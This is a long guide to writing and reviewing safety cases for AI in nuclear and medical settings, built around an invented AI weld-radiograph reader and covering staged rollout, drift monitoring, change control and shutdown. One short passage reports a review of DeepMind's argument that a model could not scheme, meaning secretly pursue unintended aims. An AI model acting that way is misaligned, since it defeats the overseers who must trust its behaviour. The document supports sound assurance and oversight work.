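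| Context C3 | "Acceptably safe" means an average of no more than 0.01 radioactive leaks per project from missed defects, with every reasonably practicable precaution in place |
| Context C4 | Inspectors check every reported defect with ultrasound before anyone repairs or passes the weld |
| Assumption A1 | A missed crack or unfused area has a 1% chance of leaking after all later checks |
| Strategy S1 | Consider each way in which the hazard analysis found that the reader could contribute to harm |
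| Goal G2 | At least 99% of films outside the conditions in C2 go to a radiographer |
| Solution for G2 | In a test, the software diverted all 299 unsuitable films |
| Goal G3 | The reader finds at least 95% of cracks and unfused areas |
| Solution for G3 | It found 92 out of 93, under a test plan that allowed one miss |
| Goal G4 | Each clearance belongs to the right weld and lapses if anyone reworks the weld |
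| Solution for G4 | Code review and tests of the records software |
| Goal G5 | The site can check every reported defect with ultrasound |
| Solution for G5 | A staffing plan for 1,000 ultrasonic inspections per project; **no evidence about the number of false alarms** |

The 95% in G3 comes from the earlier hazard analysis, which used the leak limit in C3 and the assumption in A1. The test results for G2 and G3 are just enough to support those goals with 95% confidence. G4 concerns conventional software, which engineers can check with established methods.

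G5 has only half of the evidence it needs. About 190 of the 1,000 ultrasonic inspections will go to real defects, which leaves 810 for false alarms. The project has 9,800 films without an actionable defect, so G5 is true only if the reader wrongly flags fewer than about 8.3% of them. Most of those films show sound welds, and the developers have never tested the models on sound welds. With too many false alarms, welds will have to wait for inspection, or someone will start passing reported cracks without the ultrasonic check.

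G1 cannot be established while this gap remains, however strong the other evidence is, because S1 requires all four goals to be true. The gap also puts G3 at risk, because if a later test reveals too many false alarms, the companies will probably raise the threshold, and the result of 92 out of 93 would no longer apply.

The companies could close the gap by running the reader on 500 films drawn at random from those without an actionable defect. If it flagged no more than 30, they could be 95% confident that the rate at which it flags such films was below 8.3%. A reader with a true rate of 5% would pass that test about 87% of the time. A full safety case would need further goals, such as showing that no other reasonably practicable precaution remains and that an attacker could not tamper with the scans.

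### Extending the argument to the whole system

The fragment relies on a hazard analysis and an operating domain, and either could be wrong. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to justify both as part of a safety case for a whole autonomous system. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two arguments support this claim, one for operation inside the defined operating context and one for operation outside it.

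SACE has eight stages. Developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and specify how the system must operate to avoid harm. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design, and look for new failures that the design could introduce, repeating these steps for each level of the design. The seventh stage covers operation outside the defined context, and the eighth covers verification. If a component uses machine learning, AMLAS covers the detailed work on the model.

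Black squares on a SACE diagram mark places that need a separate argument for confidence. One is beside the list of hazardous scenarios, because controlling every listed hazard is not enough if the list is incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose developers list "walls" but not what the walls are made of. The developers could then overlook glass walls, which some sensors cannot detect. A description of the weld reader's task that mentioned pipes but not wall thickness would have the same weakness.

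For the weld reader, the seventh stage deals with films from outside the operating domain. G2 covers whether the software recognises these films and passes them to a radiographer. The authors also need to show that enough radiographers will still be able to read difficult films after the models take over the easier ones.

SACE covers work before deployment and considers one system at a time. It also assumes that someone has defined "sufficiently safe", which depends partly on who bears the risk. Habli and colleagues address this in their Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument by putting an ethics argument based on PRAISE at the top. A system safety argument based on SACE supports it, and arguments about the individual models support the system argument. General-purpose models, such as language models, have their own kind of argument, which is still at an early stage.

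This structure lets an assessor follow one hazard through every level. In one of Habli and colleagues' examples, a model recommends doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can cause serious harm. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers changed the model's inputs and penalized large changes during training. This reduced the rate to 8%, still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The system argument would have to show how doctors or other software would catch dangerous recommendations, and the ethics argument would have to show why the remaining risk is fair to patients.

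In the weld case, false alarms matter at all three levels. The model argument must include their rate, the system argument depends on having enough ultrasonic inspectors to check them, and the ethics argument must cover the repair crews who could face extra risk for no benefit. Habli and colleagues illustrate BIG with fragments from several industries rather than one complete case, and call for case studies of real AI systems.

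### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim may be false or why the support for it may fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. For G3, it might be a site trial in which the reader missed 6 of 20 cracks. An undercutting defeater weakens the support without showing the claim is false. For example, if the 93 test defects came from only a few faulty welding runs, they would count as far fewer than 93 independent tests, although the reader might still find 95% of cracks.

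Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, made a systematic search for defeaters part of their method for writing safety cases. They had seen existing methods struggle with autonomous systems that use machine learning. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the method as combining three perspectives. Safety case writers build a sound positive argument, look for defeaters and try to resolve them, then decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain.

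*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that, under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above that one. "Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate" is a defeater for G5, so G5 and G1 are unsupported, but G2, G3 and G4 are unaffected. The companies could refute the defeater with a test or change the system so that it no longer applies. They could not reasonably accept it as a residual doubt, because they do not know how large the problem is.

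Developers sometimes accept doubts without this kind of estimate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers found that DeepMind had not quantified the risks from the remaining defeaters or explained why they were acceptable.

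Some authors measure confidence by counting defeaters. In a notation called Baconian probability, 9|10 means that a team has resolved nine out of ten. This ignores how important each one is. The weld case would score 9|10 if its team had answered nine trivial objections and still had no tests on sound welds, and 9|9 if the team had never raised the tenth. A better check is whether the team searched thoroughly for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories because engineers had no standard way to look for them.

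### RegLab's mock case

Regulators and companies can also practise on an imaginary system. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project did this for an AI that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear power plant. According to the American Nuclear Society, the participants developed a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material, and environmental protection, then examined it over two workshops.

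They wanted the AI to justify its outputs in a way that people could measure and audit. But OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* records their conclusion that explainability alone is insufficient for uses with high safety consequences. An explanation doesn't help when the AI gives no warning of a failing pump, and a heat map doesn't help when the weld reader misses a crack, so the plant still needs other layers of protection.

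The participants also distinguished having a lot of data from having suitable data. A reactor that has run smoothly for twenty years has millions of normal readings but few examples of real faults. They suggested independent checks on the data, records of where it came from, and tight limits to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. They also noted that giving regulators live plant data could change who is legally responsible for acting on it, which a dutyholder should settle before building the connection.

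The exercise did not establish how to justify such a system. Participants recommended working groups on verification standards, the practical limits of AI, and residual risk management. They thought the format was effective, but their approval is weak evidence that it would help reviewers find mistakes in a real safety case, because the plant was imaginary and had no hidden faults.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

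In his 2009 official review of the Nimrod accident, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 had widely assumed it was "safe anyway". The Nimrod had by then been in service for more than thirty years.

The fire that destroyed the aircraft probably started when leaking fuel touched a hot air duct. The safety case included this hazard, but the manufacturer, BAE Systems, never assessed it properly. When the company presented its work as complete, 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% had no risk classification. The fire hazard was in both groups. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classified it as tolerable on inadequate grounds. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE Systems' work without reading its reports.

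Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. The review therefore supports the method in principle, but it also shows that three organisations could work on a safety case for years without finishing its most important analysis.

### Confirmation bias and the lack of evidence

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued more broadly in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A team that has to support G3 will be inclined to accept a convenient set of test films and to find reasons to exclude a film on which the reader failed. Leveson argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias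 among the standing criticisms of safety cases, along with poor guidance on writing arguments, dependence on the regulatory culture, and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

Leveson also objected that there was little evidence that safety cases work, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Accident statistics are unlikely to provide that evidence. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, then adopts safety cases. It would need 30 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Even if safety cases halved the rate, the industry would have only a 22% chance of going that long without an accident. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, when they are improving equipment, training and inspection too, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

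Researchers could test whether a structured argument helps reviewers find design mistakes. They could plant known mistakes in the designs of several systems and give two groups of reviewers the same evidence, one with a structured argument and the other with an ordinary report. If the first group found no more mistakes than the second, it would be hard to justify the effort of writing the argument.

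A defender of safety cases can reply that prescriptive certification has the same bias, since a developer who follows a checklist also wants to pass, and that a written argument at least gives critics specific steps to challenge. This reply is good as long as someone does challenge those steps, so most of the proposed remedies involve arranging for people to do so.

### Independent challenge and cases for unsafety

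Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases" that would focus on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. Some researchers have since proposed that AI developers submit risk cases alongside safety cases.

Assurance 2.0 includes a similar remedy. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its use of counterclaims and counter-cases to reduce confirmation bias. For example, a separate team might argue that the weld reader is unsafe at this site. It could try to show that a new welding process produces cracks unlike those in the tests, or that inspectors skip the ultrasonic check when they are behind schedule. The team that wrote the safety case would have to answer each point with evidence.

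A counter-case gives the team writing it a reason to find problems, but it takes skilled people away from other work. Because the team has to argue that the system is dangerous, it may also present a tolerable risk as unacceptable. The dutyholder still has to weigh the safety case and the counter-case, and the manager who does this should not have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, so formal independence is not enough. Reviewers need time to read the evidence, access to the original test records, and the authority to delay deployment. The dutyholder should also bring them in early. If reviewers first see the weld case a week before the site stops hiring radiographers, managers will be reluctant to act on a serious objection.

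### Language models as authors and critics

Writing a safety case can take months of skilled work, so there is considerable interest in having language models do part of it. According to the American Nuclear Society, the US Department of Energy announced in April 2026 that it had completed a demonstration in which a tool from the company Everstar generated a chapter of a nuclear licence application. OECD NEA (2025) lists the use of AI in developing safety cases as one of the topics for RegLab's later rounds in 2026 and 2027.

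In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman looked for evidence that language models are suited to this work. They found 14 publications, eight of which described a test. Some tests quizzed models about the notation, although the answers were in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had listed.

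Graydon and Lehman were not convinced, because the models might have seen the published examples during training and the examples were much smaller than a real safety case. Nobody had shown that a model could produce or assess a full one. They also doubted the savings, because thinking through a safety case is harder than typing it. Checking a model's draft is a different task from writing one, and researchers do not know how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman suggest that a checklist of common defeaters might help people as much as a language model would.

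In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro to translate 285 claims from real safety cases, rather than small academic examples, into a simple logical form that software could check. Gemini changed or lost the meaning of 36 claims (13%). For example, it dropped a clause explaining that something was "necessary to support safe operations". If a conclusion depends on ten claims, and each has an independent 13% chance of such an error, all ten will be translated correctly only about a quarter of the time.

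In another experiment, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro listed defeaters for HARDENS, a project that built a demonstration protection system for a nuclear reactor. Both identified many of the main risks, such as missing requirements and errors in the compiler. They missed the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, although they found its general class.

Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose each model lists 40 defeaters and 23 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 23, or about 70. The two lists contain 57 different defeaters, so about 13 remain to be found. Bloomfield also estimated a total of about 70, but treated it as speculation. The method assumes that the two models search independently. Models trained on similar text are likely to find the same defeaters, which makes the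 lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

Language models have improved greatly since these experiments, so current ones would probably make fewer translation errors and find more of the important defeaters. Bloomfield's main concern would remain, which is that people come to understand a system by struggling to write its safety case. British nuclear regulators expect a safety case to demonstrate this understanding. If a model wrote a flawless case for the weld reader and nobody at the site had thought through the operating domain, staff might not realise that a new welding process had made the case obsolete.

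A dutyholder can reduce this risk by having its own engineers write the argument and list the defeaters before asking a model for more. The engineers can then investigate the defeaters it suggests themselves. Bloomfield warns that this can be distracting because almost anything might be a defeater, so the team has to judge which ones matter for its plant.

### What an assessor should read first

An assessor should start with the context of the top claim, because the context can greatly narrow the claim. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that responds to instructions in ordinary language. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the context is a driving simulator, so the case does not support using SimLingo on a real street.

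The assessor should then decide which parts of the argument look weakest before reading the safety case's own assessment of them. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend this order to reduce bias. If that assessment omits a weakness the assessor noticed, the omission is a good place to start asking questions.

| Sign of a weak case | How it might appear in the weld case |
|---|---|
| The evidence is about a different system | The test report covers version 2 of the models, but the site uses version 3 |
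| An average supports a claim about the worst defects | The authors use a 90% detection rate for all defects to show that the reader finds cracks |
| Open problems are missing from the summary | An appendix recommends "further work" on false alarms, but the summary does not mention them |
| The authors report no remaining doubts | The list of defeaters is empty, or a single sentence dismisses each one |
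| One interested party controls the evidence | The vendor chose the films, ran the test and wrote the report |
| Writing the case changed nothing | The threshold, procedures and staffing plan are the same as in the first proposal |

An assessor with only a day can choose one serious hazard and follow it from the hazard list to the original test records. Anyone who had done this for the Nimrod's fuel and hot air duct would have found that the analysis was unfinished.

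## Introducing, monitoring and changing the system

Even a sound safety case is partly a prediction, because it is written before anyone at the site has relied on the system. A dutyholder can check the prediction by giving the system authority in stages and collecting evidence at each stage. The dutyholder then has to keep checking, because the plant, the staff and the software will change.

### Four stages of introduction

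CISA and its partners advise operators to begin testing away from the working plant. Early tests can use a simple simulation, which lets engineers find and fix mistakes quickly, and later ones should use realistic equipment that controls nothing. Operators should test the system in the plant only after it has done well enough in these earlier tests.

In the plant, the system starts with shadow running, in which it processes live data but its outputs do not affect operations. The table gives a possible plan for the weld reader, with limits taken from the invented safety case in the previous section.

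| Stage | What the weld reader does | Evidence needed to advance | Result that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Reads every film, but radiographers and repair crews never see its verdicts | It flags no more than 30 of 500 random films without an actionable defect, and handles every scanner and film type on site | It misses a kind of defect that it found in the developer's tests |
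| Advice only | Shows its verdict after a radiographer has read the film and recorded a decision | It misses no more than 1 of 93 cracks and unfused areas, and radiographers find at least as many defects with it as without it | Radiographers often change right answers to wrong ones |
| Limited authority with extra checks | Clears films of pipes that will not carry radioactive water, while inspectors check a sample of those welds with ultrasound | Samples from several projects show that missed defects stay within the limit | The ultrasound finds more missed cracks than the limit allows, or an alarm has no clear explanation |
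| Wider use | Clears films of more kinds of pipe, with permanent monitoring | Each new kind of pipe goes through the earlier stages | A missed crack or a new welding process puts the evidence in doubt |

Disagreements are the most useful result of shadow running. If the reader flags a weld that the radiographer cleared, an ultrasonic inspection can show which was right. The company also needs to inspect some welds that both cleared, because comparing their results won't reveal a crack that both missed.

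Shadow running cannot show how the AI reader will affect the people who use it, because radiographers don't see its results and so cannot be misled by them. The company learns this only once it starts showing radiographers the results as advice, while a person still reads every film.

Staged approval may become a legal route in British healthcare. In September 2026 an independent commission recommended that the medicines regulator allow new AI models to be used under close supervision before fuller authorisation. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The government had not responded to the recommendations at the time of publication.

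### Why local trials matter

Many American hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside its developer had tested it properly. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

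Researchers often judge such models by the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it, which would be 50% with guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan researchers used a different definition of sepsis and excluded predictions made after a clinician had acted.

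Epic has since replaced the model with version 2, released in 2022, which can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Version 2 scored 82% to 92% and did better than version 1 at all four.

The sites still differed greatly. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set its alert threshold at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, and another at 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients or receive many more false alerts. At Michigan, the model could not reliably predict 30% of sepsis cases, because they developed within an hour of the patient's arrival and before a blood count was available. That limitation depends on how fast a hospital runs its blood tests,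 so a developer could not have measured it for every customer.

Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients. A dutyholder's best chance to do a clean shadow run is before its staff come to rely on the system.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, is a better model for introducing AI. It compared AI-supported screening with the usual procedure of two readings. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists first looked at the images without the AI's marks. Examinations that the AI failed to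 process went through the usual procedure.

As a safety check, the researchers had also decided in advance to continue only if the AI group had more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women once about 80,000 women had enrolled in the trial. The AI group had 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group, so the trial continued.

The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, because detecting more cancers does not prove that a system misses fewer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, and its upper end is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as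 their limit. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual procedure, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

This is strong evidence for the procedure in that setting. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines and were read at one centre, so a clinic with other equipment would still need a local trial.

A single weld shop could not copy the whole design. In the earlier example, the weld reader misses 20 actionable defects in 10,000 films, or 2 per 1,000, which is close to the rate of interval cancers, so a trial with similar statistical power would need roughly 100,000 films, or ten projects. A shop can still set limits in advance, run an interim check and return to ordinary reading when the AI fails.

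### Pressure to relax controls early

ONR advises starting with strict controls and relaxing them as experience grows. This approach depends on the system failing safely in the meantime. In waste sorting, for example, operators could count false positives and false negatives during early operation and use the results to design the permanent checks.

Strict controls cost money from the first day, but a missed crack may not leak for years. In the earlier example, radiographers need 833 hours to read every film, but only about 95 hours to read the 670 films that the weld reader flags and a 5% sample of the rest. As long as the company has radiographers read every film, it pays for the AI and saves almost nothing.

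Collecting the evidence takes more than two projects, because it requires finding 93 cracks and unfused areas and a project has only about 40. A company that has promised its investors savings on the first project will be tempted to relax the controls too early. Companies could speed up the tests by deliberately making defective welds for them, or by sharing results with other sites that use the same equipment. They should also budget for full reading until the evidence is complete.

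A period without accidents does not show that a control is unnecessary, because the control may have prevented them. The company should count how often each control caught a mistake. If full reading caught six cracks that the weld reader had cleared, the company has reason to keep full reading even if there have been no leaks. If there were several hundred cracks and the weld reader missed none of them, the company has a good case for reading only samples. Relaxing one control at a time makes it easier to find the cause if results get worse.

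### What to monitor

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that measures such as processor and memory use can stay normal while the data changes and the model's answers get worse. Their review of 44 studies found that few researchers had evaluated monitoring methods in realistic or long-running use. A dutyholder should therefore test its own monitoring, for example by feeding in films from outside the operating domain.

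Drift can be gradual or sudden. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model that American veterans' hospitals use, and treated the shift from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic began, as sudden drift. An annual review might be enough for gradual drift, but a new batch of film can change a weld reader's results overnight.

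| What to track | Example for the weld reader | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Contrast, wall thickness and scanner brightness | Films that differ from those in the tests |
| Outputs | Share of films flagged, and the spread of scores | A change in the films, the welds or the software |
| Confirmed results | False alarms that ultrasound disproves, and defects found in cleared welds | A change in accuracy |
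| People | Reading times, and how often radiographers overrule the reader | Rushed checks or falling trust |
| Reference films | Verdicts on a fixed set of known films | A change in the scanner or software |

Inputs and outputs are useful because the company can measure them immediately, but it may not learn for months whether a verdict was right. *TRIAGE* recommends these indirect signs in medicine, along with periodic tests on new cases. It also warns that stable overall figures can hide drift in one group, so the company should track thick and thin pipes separately.

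*From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* suggests that each site keep a reference set and score it again on a schedule. If the model is static, a new verdict on a stored image points to a change in the software or computer, so the test checks the equipment more than the model. If a technician also rescans the physical films, the test covers the scanner too. It doesn't measure how the model handles new kinds of weld, because the reference films never change.

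### Measuring misses when nobody checks cleared items

MASAI measured missed cancers by waiting up to two years for them to appear. A weld company can similarly trace every defect found in a pressure test or later inspection back to the original film. That takes years, and a defect may leak before anyone finds it, so the company also needs to check a sample of the cleared films.

The company can sample suspicious films more heavily and still get a fair estimate if it weights the results. In the earlier example, 1,484 cleared films score between 0.2 and 0.5, and 7,846 score below 0.2. Suppose a radiographer reads half of the higher-scoring films and finds seven missed defects, then reads a tenth of the others and finds one. The estimated total is 7 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 24 missed defects. If tests with seeded films show that the radiographer notices only 80% of defects, the estimate rises to 24 /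 0.8 = 30. Finding one more or one fewer defect in the low-scoring group would change this estimate by more than 12, so a single project gives only a rough figure.

Some systems are harder to score because people act on their predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes this problem in medicine, where treatment can prevent the outcome that a model predicted. The same thing happens in predictive maintenance. Suppose a model warns about 50 pumps, 40 of which would have failed, and a crew replaces 35 of those 40 in time. Only five fail, so the records appear to show 45 false alarms instead of 10.

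The crew can avoid this mistake by checking for wear on the pumps it removes. Another method is a randomised trial. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* proposes assigning whole hospitals or units to work with or without a model and comparing the results. A plant could do this with groups of pumps if it keeps all of them on the normal maintenance schedule.

### A control chart for the weld reader

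A company needs a rule for deciding whether a change in its results is due to more than chance. CISA suggests statistical process control, which factories have long used to monitor production. Suppose the weld reader processes 500 films a week and normally flags 6.7% of them. The average is 33.5 flags a week, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.067 × 0.933), or about 5.6. A basic control chart raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means at least 51 flags or at most 16. If nothing has changed, chance will cause an alarm about once every eight years.

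This chart is slow to reveal small changes. If the rate rises to 9%, or 45 flags a week, the chart takes about five weeks on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each week, the company takes the number of flags, subtracts 39 (about halfway between 33.5 and 45), and adds the result to a running total. The company resets the total to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and investigates if it exceeds 15.

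| Week | Flags | Flags minus 39 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 48 | 9 | 18: alarm |

None of these counts would have triggered the basic chart. The alarm does not identify the cause, which might be a dirty scanner, a new batch of film or worse welding. If the welds are worse, the reader may be working properly.

Neither chart would reveal the most dangerous failure, which is the reader no longer finding any cracks. In the earlier example, it finds 8 cracks in 10,000 films, so losing them would reduce the number of flags by only 0.4 a week, far less than the normal variation.

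The company therefore needs a separate test for misses. It could inspect a random sample of welds with ultrasound and record whether the reader flagged each crack or unfused area that the ultrasound finds. The test compares the hypothesis that the reader still finds 95% of these defects with the hypothesis that it now finds only 80%. A miss is four times as likely at the lower rate (0.20 / 0.05), and a detection is slightly less likely (0.80 / 0.95). The logarithms of these ratios are 1.39 and −0.17, so the company can add 8 points for each miss and subtract 1 for each detection, again without letting the total fall below zero.

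With an alarm at 20 points, the test needs about 25 defects on average to detect a fall to 80%, and gives a false alarm about once in 650 defects if the rate is still 95%. But if the company inspects a quarter of its welds with ultrasound, it will find only about ten such defects per project, so the alarm could take two or three projects. That is too slow to protect a plant from a change the company already knows about. Before welders adopt a new process, the company should make test welds with it and check how the reader performs on them.

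### Which changes need revalidation

ONR says not every change requires complete revalidation. It wants dutyholders to assess whether a change affects the system's inputs, its data quality, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. For the weld reader, the results might look like this.

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Moving the software to another computer | Compare every verdict on the reference films |
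| Replacing the scanner with another of the same model | Rescan the physical reference films and compare |
| Lowering the decision threshold | Choose it on old test films, confirm it on new ones, and check that there are enough ultrasonic inspectors for the extra alarms |
| Retraining either model | Repeat the full tests on films that the developers have never seen |
| Using the reader on thicker pipes | Test it on those pipes and revise the operating domain and safety case |
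| Ending the radiographer's review of flagged films | Repeat the hazard analysis and the trials with people, although the software is the same |

The last change is easy to overlook because no engineer modifies the software. The company's change procedure should therefore cover staffing, working methods and welding materials, and the welding department should know that it must tell the AI's owner before changing a process.

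### Why continuous learning is hard to assure

A model that learns in service makes this occasional problem constant, because every update needs new tests. If the weld reader updated itself every night, the company would need at least 59 fresh cracks and unfused areas each day to show that the reader still found 95% of them, but a whole project supplies only about 40.

The model could also learn to repeat its own mistakes. When it clears a cracked weld and nobody checks the film, the film enters the records as an example of sound metal. Training on those records teaches the next version to clear similar cracks with more confidence. The company would see fewer alarms and might conclude that its welding had improved.

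Comparing each version only with the one before it gives weak protection against gradual decline. If the company accepts any update that lowers the detection rate by no more than one percentage point, ten updates could take the rate from 95% to 85%. Every version should have to meet the original requirement.

Never updating a model has risks too, because the conditions it is used in change. According to the health technology news site HTN, the British commission on AI in healthcare argued that models need regular upkeep to stay safe and that the current rules make this difficult. A practical compromise is to collect data continuously but retrain the model offline. The company can then test the new version, run it in shadow mode beside the old one, and replace the old one only if the results justify it.

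### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for some future updates when they first apply to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says that a plan for these updates should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) explains that the method for making changes has to cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates.

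If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that the manufacturer must follow the plan exactly. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

A plan for the weld reader might allow retraining with more films from the same steel, thickness range and scanner. The new version would have to miss no more than 1 of 93 new cracks and unfused areas, flag no more than 30 of 500 films that have no actionable defect, and do no worse than the old version in any band of wall thickness. If it failed any test, the old version would stay in use. The plan would not cover thicker pipes or a smaller role for the radiographer.

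The weakness of this approach is that the regulator approves a method before anyone has seen the model it will produce. The method depends on its tests, which become less reliable if the developers judge every update on the same films. A hidden set of films that an independent assessor refreshes would help. The plan also cannot cover changes nobody foresaw. A British nuclear licensee could use a similar plan within its modification procedure, but would still have to show that each update fits the plan.

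### Moving to another site

A company that has used a model successfully at one site will want to use it at others. ONR expects the dutyholder to reassess the safety case and validate the system again, because the system's performance may depend on details of the first site. General lessons from the first site can make this faster.

If the weld reader moved from a submarine works to a power station, the company could reuse the list of hazards, the test methods and the evidence about the records software. It would have to compare the steel, pipe thicknesses, film and scanners at the two sites, then repeat the shadow running and use local films to set the threshold. It would also need to run a trial with the new site's radiographers, who might be less experienced or have less time. The same software can need very different settings in organisations that do similar work, as Epic's model showed.

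The second site should not begin at the first site's current stage, where radiographers read only a sample of cleared films, even if its managers ask to. The evidence that justified sampling came from the first site's own welds.

### Reporting incidents and keeping records

A British nuclear site licence already requires the licensee to record, investigate and report incidents. For the weld reader, staff should report missed cracks, verdicts attached to the wrong weld, unexplained changes in results, and occasions when someone bypassed the system to get work done. They should also report mistakes that another check caught, such as a crack that the reader missed and ultrasound found, because the same failure may affect other welds.

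People are more likely to report problems if reporting is easy and someone responds. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (Taylor, 2026) quotes the head of England's health safety investigator, who wants patients and staff to have easy ways to raise concerns about AI. The *Summary minutes* of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare show that the commission discussed giving feedback to staff who report incidents. It later recommended that the public be able to search for incidents involving particular devices. A similar register for industrial AI would let operators learn from failures at other plants, such as a missed crack, although vendors might resist it and it would have to leave out security-sensitive details.

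An investigator needs to reconstruct what the system did. CISA advises operators to log inputs, outputs and times, and to identify the AI in the log separately from people and other machines. For each weld, the company should keep the scanned image, the model version, the threshold, the score, the system's verdict, and the radiographer's decisions before and after seeing that verdict. It should also keep a working copy of every version it has used, so that investigators can run the same film through the version that first read it.

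These records also help the company find other mistakes. If an inspector finds a crack that the reader missed six years earlier, engineers can list every weld of the same type that the same version cleared and inspect those first. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for six months, which is far too short for this. A weld may stay in service for sixty years, and the company should keep its record for as long. If each scan takes up 100 megabytes, 10,000 scans need only one terabyte.

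### Switching the system off

Before it starts using the AI, the dutyholder should decide what would make it stop. CISA recommends setting performance and safety thresholds below which a plant returns to its non-AI systems. For the weld reader, the company might stop immediately if it suspects someone has tampered with the scans, if a clearance is attached to the wrong weld, or if the reader misses a crack in a radioactive pipe and nobody can explain why. It might also stop if the monitoring fails for more than a week, because nobody would then know how well the reader was working.

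Any radiographer or shift manager should be able to stop the system without asking permission. Only someone who has read the investigation and has no financial interest in a quick restart should decide whether to turn it back on. CISA also wants incident plans to explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, so that staff do not have to work this out during an emergency.

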